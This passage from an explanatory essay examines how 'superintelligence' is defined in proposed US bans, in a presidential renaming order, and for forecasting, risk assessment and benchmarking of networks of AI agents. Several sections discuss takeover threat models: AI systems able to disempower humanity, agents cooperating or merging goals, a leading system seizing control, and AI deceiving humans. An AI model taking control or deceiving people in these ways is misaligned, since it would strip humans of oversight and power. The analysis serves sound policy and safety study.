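- It can potentially let a device or piece of software change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, which would pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

This definition sets an unusually low bar for capability. A system that only matches people across most tasks is an AGI, and it would count as a superintelligence if it also had the other characteristics. A network could therefore contain many systems that legally count as superintelligences, even if none of them were superhuman.

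Whether the bill's definition of superintelligence covers a network of narrow services is less clear. The bill defines an "AI system" as "a particular model, program, or tool", but it defines superintelligence as a kind of "artificial intelligence", which it treats more broadly as technology, so a network might qualify. Under federal law, courts must also read singular words as including the plural unless the context suggests otherwise, so "a device" could mean several devices. That rule doesn't establish that a court may add the devices' abilities together.

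The bill's obligations are much narrower than its definition. They apply to developers of individual systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a network contained 1,000 models that each took 10²⁵ operations to train, their total would be 100 times the threshold, but no developer would have to submit any of them for testing.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban a year later. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plans from 3 September 2026, covered any AI system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September they had changed the wording. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The earlier wording would have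 banned an AI equal to a typical person, but the later wording would not necessarily do so.

Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system must be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. This part of the definition doesn't compare the system's intelligence with anyone's, so it could apply to a large population of cooperating human-level AIs. The summary also uses the plural "AI systems" here. The sponsors had groups in mind, because the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders gave the coordination of over 1,000 OpenAI agents as a reason for the ban.

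This is probably the best existing wording for a network with no superhuman member, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. The answer also depends on other people's defences, so a system might be illegal one year and legal the next if hospitals and power companies improve their security.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include an AI system's ability to help design nuclear or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions. A regulator could test individual models for some of these before they joined a network. The list would not cover a market of AI systems if none of them had these abilities on its own.

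Neither chamber has passed the bill. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House and Senate versions both went to committees. The House version would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This threshold, too, applies to each system separately.

The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. A treaty would need a more precise definition than either bill has, because each country would have reason to choose the reading that exempted its own projects.

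### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

The US government now uses the term much more broadly, for artificial intelligence in general. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their communications. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

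Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition as covering everything that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A spam filter would count, as would a network with no superhuman member and each member of that network by itself. The definition therefore doesn't help distinguish a superintelligence from any other AI.

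This definition may be temporary. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new one for legislation. The order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and only Congress can change the statute. No new definition seems to have appeared in public. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that Trump later promised to make the term mandatory, without saying who would have to use it.

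### Choosing a definition for a purpose

A forecaster needs an event that people can recognise when it happens. For that purpose, the best candidate for superintelligence is anything that one operator can put to work on a chosen task, whether it is a single model or a million agents. A whole market is a poor candidate because nobody can test it. The forecaster should compare the candidate with a group of experts of a stated size who use the technology of a stated year, so that the standard doesn't keep rising.

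Forecasters should also give a separate date for the best single model. Otherwise, if an organised group of AIs passes the test in 2030 and no single model passes until 2034, forecasters who predicted either year could claim to be right.

The choice of comparison class affects forecasts less if AI improves very quickly. Amadori and colleagues observe that experts use "artificial superintelligence" both for AI that surpasses the brightest people and for AI that surpasses humanity combined. Some of those who fear extinction expect AI that meets the first standard to meet the second soon after it is built. The two definitions would give nearly the same date if that took a month, but if it took twenty years, a forecast would be almost useless without specifying the definition.

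A prohibition has to specify what developers may not build and who is responsible for violations, especially when the penalty can be 20 years in prison. Its definition of superintelligence is therefore best applied to everything that one developer or operator controls, including all the copies of a model and any agents working together. Otherwise, a company could avoid the ban by dividing a superintelligence among ten subsidiaries, each of which owns a harmless part.

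The best individual experts are the most practical standard for a ban. A typical person is too low a standard, because the law would then prohibit any AGI. Humanity as a whole is too high, because a developer's system could exceed every lower standard before the law applied. Testers can also recruit leading experts, but not all of humanity. The drawback is that this standard would prohibit some harmless systems, but a ban meant to prevent an irreversible mistake has to apply before the danger is certain.

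Even a well-written ban would not work well for the market case, because no single company would have built the superintelligence. If a thousand firms each ran legal services, a court would struggle to decide which of them had broken the law. Governments would need rules about how AI systems trade and communicate, like the layers of protection that DeepMind's researchers proposed for patchwork AGI.

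Which AI system or group of systems a risk assessment should cover depends on the danger. An assessment of takeover risk should cover all the AI systems that might cooperate, whoever owns them. It should compare them with the people who would have to resist, including the AI tools those people would have at the time, so DeepMind's 2010 standard would be misleading here.

Assessing the risk of gradual disempowerment works best by comparing AI systems with ordinary workers, and the comparison has to include cost. An AI that does a job slightly worse than a person at a hundredth of the price may still replace that person. This AI would not be a superintelligence under any definition in the table, so an assessor who waited for superintelligence could miss the danger completely.

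### Whether the question is merely verbal

The question is partly about words, because the answer depends so much on definitions. Two people could agree about everything the AI services in the market can do, who owns them and how they affect people's lives, but disagree about whether to call the market a superintelligence, and no experiment could show which of them was right.

People who define "superintelligence" differently can find out what else they disagree about by describing the systems without using the word. Casar complained that Trump wanted to encourage superintelligence. But Trump had said that he would use "superintelligence" as a name for AI, as Roll Call reports, while Casar meant AI too powerful for people to control, so they were partly talking about different things. If they described the systems without the word, they would still disagree about whether the government should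 stop companies from training more powerful ones.

Several disagreements about many AI systems also remain when people describe the systems instead of naming them:

- Whether AI systems near the human level will quickly produce far better ones. CBS News reports that the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, thinks superintelligence could arrive within one to ten years. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks today's systems are "nowhere near" people's general capabilities.
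- Whether large groups of weaker systems can do work that seems to need one much better mind.
- Whether the leading system could turn its lead into control before its rivals caught up or joined forces.
- Whether several superintelligences would stay independent or merge their goals.
- Whether people could keep control of such systems, either one at a time or as a network.

People who use the same definition of superintelligence can still disagree about whether developers will learn to control its goals in time. Amadori and colleagues found this disagreement between supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines. The two groups largely agree about how capable a superintelligence would be and how soon it might arrive, and they agree that it could outmanoeuvre people if its goals conflicted with theirs.

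Estimates of extinction risk show how wide such disagreements can be. In a list that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, Yudkowsky puts the risk above 95% and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts it at 0%. Some of this gap may come from different ideas about what the AI would be like, but a shared definition seems unlikely to remove much of it.

Depending on the definition used, a developer who runs a network of human-level agents could go to prison or receive a government contract.

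### Measuring groups of AI systems

Applying any of these definitions requires evidence about what AI systems can do together, which most benchmarks don't provide. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that popular tests, such as one covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, measure single models. High scores attract customers, investors and researchers, so companies have a strong incentive to improve whatever the benchmarks measure.

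The simplest improvement would be to run the same tests on single models and on organised groups of models, using the same amount of computation for each. Experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Zarov and colleagues already do this on a small scale. Testers should also try giving groups much more computation, because a group can be dangerous even if it is inefficient.

To apply definitions that refer to organisations, researchers need human teams to compare with AI, and such teams are expensive. Ten experts working for a month provide about 0.8 person-years of work. DeepMind's threshold of 200,000 person-years is about 240,000 times that. Researchers could test teams of 1, 10 and 100 people to see how results improve with size, but extending the trend to tens of thousands of people would take a lot of guesswork.

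Another possible comparison is with the work of whole research fields between 2010 and 2020. Developers could train a model only on text from before 2010 and give a group of its copies one year to solve some of the problems those fields worked on. This would be most practical in mathematics and computer science, where the copies wouldn't have to wait for laboratory experiments. A failure would be less informative than a success, because the model would have less text to learn from and might be much weaker than current ones.

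Breadth is easier to test. Researchers could make a long list of the cognitive tasks people do, draw 60 at random, and compare an AI system with the chosen human group on each. If the system won all 60, they could be about 95% confident that it would win at least 95% of the list, because a system that won exactly 95% would have only about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of winning all 60. They would need about 300 tasks to be equally confident that it would win at least 99%. The list should include plenty of work that people can't divide among themselves, because groups of ordinary minds are most likely to fail at it.

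A market needs a different test because nobody can instruct the whole market. A government could offer prizes for solving difficult problems and let networks of AI services compete with human organisations for them. The results would show what the market can do for a given price, though a large prize would attract more services and make the market look more capable than it normally is.
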